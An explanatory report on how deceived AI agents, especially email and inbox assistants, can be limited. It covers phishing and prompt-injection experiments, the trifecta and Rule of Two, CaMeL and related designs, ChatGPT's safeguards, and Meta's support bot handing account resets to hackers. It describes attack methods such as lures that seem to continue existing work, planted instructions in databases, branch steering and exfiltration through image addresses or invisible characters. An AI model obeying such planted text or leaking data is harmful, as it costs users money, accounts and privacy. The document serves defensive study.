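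The emails that worked tended to read like the next step in a job already under way. In one, a supposed engineer thanked the recipient for an update on moving a database and asked for an access code to finish the setup. Emails that relied on urgency or authority worked less well. GPT-5.4 caught only 25% of the emails in one set, but it caught all of them when the researchers replaced the appeals to existing commitments with authority and urgency. The samples were small, but an agent that catches appeals to authority and urgency may still be fooled by a request that seems to continue existing work.

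### Tiredness, training and rehearsal

Most of these experiments were short. The *SusBench* sessions lasted 45 minutes, while an inbox assistant reads email all day for years. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that people would do worse at work than in a short test. An automated check works the same way on the thousandth request as on the first, at least if it considers each one separately.

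Staff may forget phishing training within months, or remember it and not use it. Training a model changes its parameters, and that change doesn't fade with time, but the developer can lose it when releasing a new model, as happened between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Written guidance such as 1Password's doesn't fade either, because the model reads it each time.

The same stability helps attackers, because they can test emails on their own copy of an agent and send the victim only the one that worked. The victim's agent may never have made a mistake before that email arrives. Tan and colleagues did much the same when they revised their emails based on each agent's responses, and the agents' perfect record against the old emails did not predict how they would respond to the new ones.

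A thief who wants to fool a particular clerk can't practise on a copy of her. He would have to practise on other people, who may respond differently, and a failed attempt on the clerk herself may put her on her guard.

### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

Suppose one company has 1,000 employees who handle payments, and another has 1,000 copies of one AI agent. On average, a fraudulent email fools 1% of the delegates in each company, and each success costs the company $10,000. Assume that the employees differ so much that each has an independent 1% chance of falling for any given email. The copies are identical, so one email in 100 fools all of them and the rest fool none. A thief then sends the same email to all 1,000 delegates in one of the companies.

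| | 1,000 varied employees | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance that at least one is fooled | more than 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that all are fooled | practically zero | 1% |
| Loss in a very bad case | about $200,000 | $10 million |

A test that reported only the average failure rate would rate the two companies as equally safe, but which is safer depends on what the thief wants. If he needs only one person to give him a password, the employees are the greater risk, because one of them almost certainly will, while the copies would stop him 99 times out of 100. If he profits from every victim, the copies would usually give him nothing but occasionally let him rob the whole company at once.

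The copies lose their advantage if the thief can practise on one of his own. He needs about 100 attempts to find an email that works on it, which costs him $100 if each attempt costs $1. He can then send that email to the company and fool all 1,000 copies. Practising on other people would help him much less against the employees. If it let him find an email three times as effective as usual, like the vacation-policy one in San Diego, he would fool about 30 employees and take $300,000.

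Real employees and real copies are both less extreme than this. Employees share habits and worries, so many of them may fall for the same lure. Copies of an agent may have different instructions and be working with different material, and the same model can respond differently to the same email on different days. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that phishing could fool email agents more than 97% of the time under standing instructions chosen to bring out their weaknesses, so two companies using the same model could have very different results. But even an email that fooled only 40% of the copies would cost the company $4 million.

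Agents that run on the same model may share a flaw even when the software around the model differs. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used fake verification requests and similar tricks against five browser agents, all running on the older GPT-4o. The attacks worked on all five, with an average success rate of 67.5%. The researchers warn that a single web page could cause thousands of identical unsafe actions.

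A company could use several different models instead. In 105 *ScamWorld* tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions, so a second model would sometimes have stopped a payment that the first one made. Claude Sonnet 5 also caught every email that Tan and colleagues developed against the other agents. This protection is only partial, since the forged messages that fooled one company's model in an earlier experiment often fooled others too.

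Shared flaws are easier to repair than varied ones. Once someone discovers an email that fools all 1,000 copies of an AI agent, the developer can add a check or retrain the model, and every copy improves at once. A company with 1,000 employees has to teach each of them, and some will skip the training. But someone has to discover the attack on the copies first, and if every copy believed the email, none of them will report it.

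## Limiting what a deceived AI agent can do

If a forged email fools a thousand copies of an AI agent, the company needs a safeguard that works even when none of them detects the forgery. Security keys do this for staff, because an employee who has been fooled still can't hand over the login. Developers are trying to build AI agents with similar protection, so that a thief who completely deceives the model still can't get the money or the files. These designs usually also prevent the agent from doing some of its work.

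### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three abilities at once: reading private data, reading text that strangers can write, and sending information out. The inbox assistant has all three. A thief could email it to say that the manager wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft.

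An agent can leak data in ways that are hard to spot. For example, when it loads an image from a website, it sends the site the image's full address, which can contain stolen data. By June 2025, researchers had found attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products. The developers usually fixed the problem by blocking the route the data took rather than by making the model harder to fool.

The trifecta is about stolen data, and a thief with a forged invoice doesn't need any data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. It says that within one session an agent should be able to do no more than two of these things:

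- process input from untrustworthy sources
- use private data or sensitive systems
- change anything or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email agent in three ways. The agent could read messages only from trusted senders, but then it would miss mail from strangers, such as job applications. It could work without any private data, but then it couldn't manage a real inbox. Or it could read everything but send email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third version could do most of an inbox assistant's job, but it relies on a manager to read the drafts, and people who approve an agent's actions often don't look closely. The first version can also be attacked, because a thief who has taken over a supplier's account would count as a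 trusted sender.

An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the web, then permanently lose web access before opening the company's contracts.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, divides the work between two language models and ordinary software. It builds on Willison's earlier design, the dual LLM pattern, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose the manager asks the inbox assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

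1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It opens the notes but never shows them to the planning model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the document's name and Bob's address. It has no tools, so it can't send email or open other files.
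4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. Other people can edit the notes, so it marks the address as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rules about where data may go. One rule might allow documents to go only to addresses the manager already trusts. If Bob's address is new, the interpreter asks the manager.

Suppose a thief has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the payroll file. The line may deceive the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything, and the program contains no step that would. A cleverer thief replaces Bob's address with his own. The program then runs as planned and would send him the document. The DeepMind researchers found this flaw in the dual LLM pattern, and the rule in the last step is meant to prevent it.

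### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only actions allowed by a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that the rules about data apply to every action. Neither part depends on how easily the models are deceived. A thief who rewrites his email ten thousand times still can't add a step to the plan, but he could get past a filter that stops 99% of attacks by finding one it misses.

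The attacker may still be able to exploit the plan. If the manager asks the assistant to pay every refund that the department head has approved, the program needs a branch that pays. A false approval can send the agent down that branch without breaking control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Only the rules about data can prevent it, and someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. The DeepMind researchers gave this burden as one reason CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. The existing interpreter can also fail to track untrusted data that affects a value indirectly.

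Another gap appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. In the applicant database, they had planted an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

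The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. They tested it on five models with 949 attack cases each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. However, these were fixed attacks from an older benchmark, and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection. Multi-CaMeL's design, which keeps outside text away from every planning model, is therefore a better reason to trust it than these results.

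### How much work is lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on 112 tasks from a benchmark in which one agent delegates industrial maintenance work to four others. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two.

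These tests ran without the rules about data, so the loss comes from the fixed plans alone. Rules that blocked some actions would probably increase the loss. A single assistant working through an inbox might lose more or less than a team of agents doing maintenance work.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a note saying the invoices have moved can look in the new place, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Some programs also continued with the wrong data. When one agent couldn't find readings for the requested dates, it returned readings for nearby dates, and the program used them without detecting the difference. Stronger models lose less performance, probably because they write programs that allow for more possibilities.

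Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks a year, each worth $20, and faces ten attacks that would each cost $50,000 if they worked. Losing 13.4% of the tasks costs $2,680. If CaMeL stopped every attack, it would save money as long as more than about 0.5% of the attacks would have succeeded without it. The best-protected agents already keep the success rate of known attacks below that, so for them CaMeL might cost more than it saved. But an attacker who trained against one of those agents succeeded in most of his attempts, and such training would not let him add a step to a CaMeL plan.

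Later systems may interfere less with the agent's work. *ReasAlign* (2026) says that three of them, Progent, DRIFT and AgentArmor, balance usefulness and security much better because they can update their rules as the agent works. It adds that such systems take a lot of work to deploy because they need sophisticated rules and complex designs.

*INFUSE* adapted simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent for agents that work by typing commands to a computer. Neither version measurably reduced successful attacks, and the one based on Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. The CaMeL version kept the fixed rules but left out the quarantined model and the full interpreter. Its result shows that a developer can't get CaMeL's protection by using only its rules, but it doesn't count against the original system.

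### Simpler ways to divide the work

Some agents don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that matters. One is the dual LLM pattern. Another, in which the agent writes a program before it reads anything untrusted, is the basis of CaMeL. The table shows the other four.

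| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a short list of fixed actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading any outside text | Change the contents of an email that the agent was going to send anyway |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice | Get his own document wrongly counted as an invoice |
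| Context minimisation | The software turns the customer's message into a database search, then deletes the message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search, but not the wording of the answer |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also apply their patterns to an email and calendar assistant. They expect fixed plans to reduce its usefulness only a little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. That is true of their examples, such as telling regular collaborators about a vacation, but much less true if the manager asks the assistant to deal with the morning's email, because what needs doing depends on what the emails say.

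One way to let emails affect the plan is to restrict the form in which their contents reach the planning model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list can pass from the quarantined model to the one that acts. An assistant arranging a meeting might receive "Friday 15:00" from a list of possible times, a format that can't carry a thief's instruction to leak the calendar.

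| Task | Completed without the restriction | Completed with it | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

With the restriction, no attack succeeded on any of the tasks. The agent performed just as well when it needed only a few numbers or times, but did much worse at fixing bugs, where the explanation in the bug report matters. The restriction also doesn't stop false information from reaching the agent. The shopping agent receives each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10 and uses the median, so one fake review makes little difference, but a seller who posted hundreds could still mislead it.

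### Limits in ChatGPT

OpenAI looks for dangerous combinations of a source (a way for an attacker to influence the agent) and a sink (an ability that could do harm in the wrong circumstances). Its Safe Url system guards one sink, ChatGPT's ability to open web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address that a thief made up to carry someone's private data would not be in the crawler's records, so ChatGPT would look for another site or show the user a warning.

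OpenAI chose this check over a list of trusted websites partly because many respectable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. The check doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy. It may also let small amounts of information leak. A thief could publish two harmless pages, wait for the crawler to find both, and learn one yes-or-no fact by seeing which one the agent opens. Stealing a whole document that way would be very slow.

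ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a much broader limit. It restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off or limits Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services. An organisation's administrators can allow particular apps and actions within them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as an optional setting for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

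In Willison's terms, Lockdown Mode blocks most of the ways an agent can send data out. The inbox assistant could still help the manager think through a contract, but it could hardly run the inbox unless an administrator restored its access to email, which would also restore some of the risk.

Requests for confirmation fall between these two limits. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it. Such requests work best when they are rare and easy to understand. One read aloud by a voice assistant is harder to check than one on a screen. Even a careful manager can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could hide stolen data in a draft reply using invisible characters.

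### The Instagram takeovers

Meta's support assistant showed what can happen when nothing outside the model limits its authority. Meta announced the assistant in March 2026 as a way to resolve account problems on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026). Hackers used software to appear to be in an account owner's region, then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address.

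Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that the assistant would send a code to an address the hacker controlled simply because the hacker asked. The hacker could then reset the password and read the owner's private messages. The takeovers began around April 17 and continued into early June, and Meta notified at least 20,225 people.

Meta said in its legal notice that the assistant had "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code that should have rejected any request where the new address didn't match the one on file. This defence has some merit, because no model, however intelligent, can tell from a chat who owns an account, while a one-line comparison would have stopped every one of these requests. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the owners who had turned it on, even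 though the assistant was just as easy to persuade.

But the defence also means that Meta let the assistant start password resets for strangers without confirming that the one essential check worked. Meta had published its Rule of Two seven months before the takeovers came to light. Under that rule, the assistant needed supervision or another reliable check, because it took requests from anyone, had access to a sensitive system and could change accounts. The lesson for other companies is to test the check as hard as the model, by trying to reset someone else's account and seeing whether the system refuses. Meta disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

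### Genuine approvals that arrive by email

One objection to these designs is that an assistant forbidden to make any payment that depends on an email will reject the department head's real approval as well as a forged one.

The usual solution is to check for the approval in a record that only department heads can edit, instead of relying on the email's claim. The planning model can then write a program in which the quarantined model extracts the employee's name and the trip from each email, and the interpreter looks them up in the record. If the record shows an approval, the program pays the bank account that the payroll office has on file.

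This moves some work onto the department heads, who have to enter each approval in the record instead of just replying. It also works only for facts the company has recorded. If a new client writes that the manager promised a discount over lunch, the assistant can't look that up and has to ask the manager.

How an agent asks for approval can make a difference. In most such systems the planning model isn't given the rules, so it writes plans that the interpreter blocks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner called Prudentia that is given the rules and can plan within them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of outside text so that the agent may rely on it. If the department head emails a list of ten approved refunds, the manager could endorse the list once instead of approving ten payments. The manager would have fewer requests to read and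 might read them more carefully, but one mistaken endorsement would release all ten payments.

There will still be some requests that nobody can check in time. For those, the assistant must still balance the risk of obeying forgeries against the risk of refusing genuine requests, and CaMeL can only enforce whichever choice the company makes.

### Which jobs can be made safe

The company can make much of the inbox assistant's work safe enough to give to an agent that is sometimes fooled. For each job below, it can say in advance which actions could do harm and have ordinary software check them.

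| Job | Limit enforced by ordinary software | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | The agent can't send, pay or open web addresses | Mislead the manager |
| Arrange meetings | Only times from a fixed list pass from emails to the calendar | Waste an hour of the manager's day |
| Pay regular suppliers | Payments go only to the account on file, up to a daily limit | Bill for goods he never sent |
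| Refund travel | The software looks up each approval in the company's record | Claim for a trip he never took, if the department head approved it |
| Share files | Files go only to people already entitled to see them | Use a colleague's stolen account |

A thief can still do some damage in every row, but the company can estimate the worst case before it turns the agent on. It can also have a person check exceptions, for example by phoning a supplier to confirm new bank details.

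Other jobs need open-ended judgement, such as deciding which strangers deserve the manager's time, negotiating with a new client, or responding to a complaint that doesn't fit any category. The reason for acting is in the message itself. A planning model that can't read the message can't make these decisions well, because a number or a choice from a list can't convey an unfamiliar problem. The agent therefore has to read the message, and the company has to limit what the agent can commit to. For example, the company could let the assistant offer a new client a meeting, which the manager can cancel, but not sign a contract.
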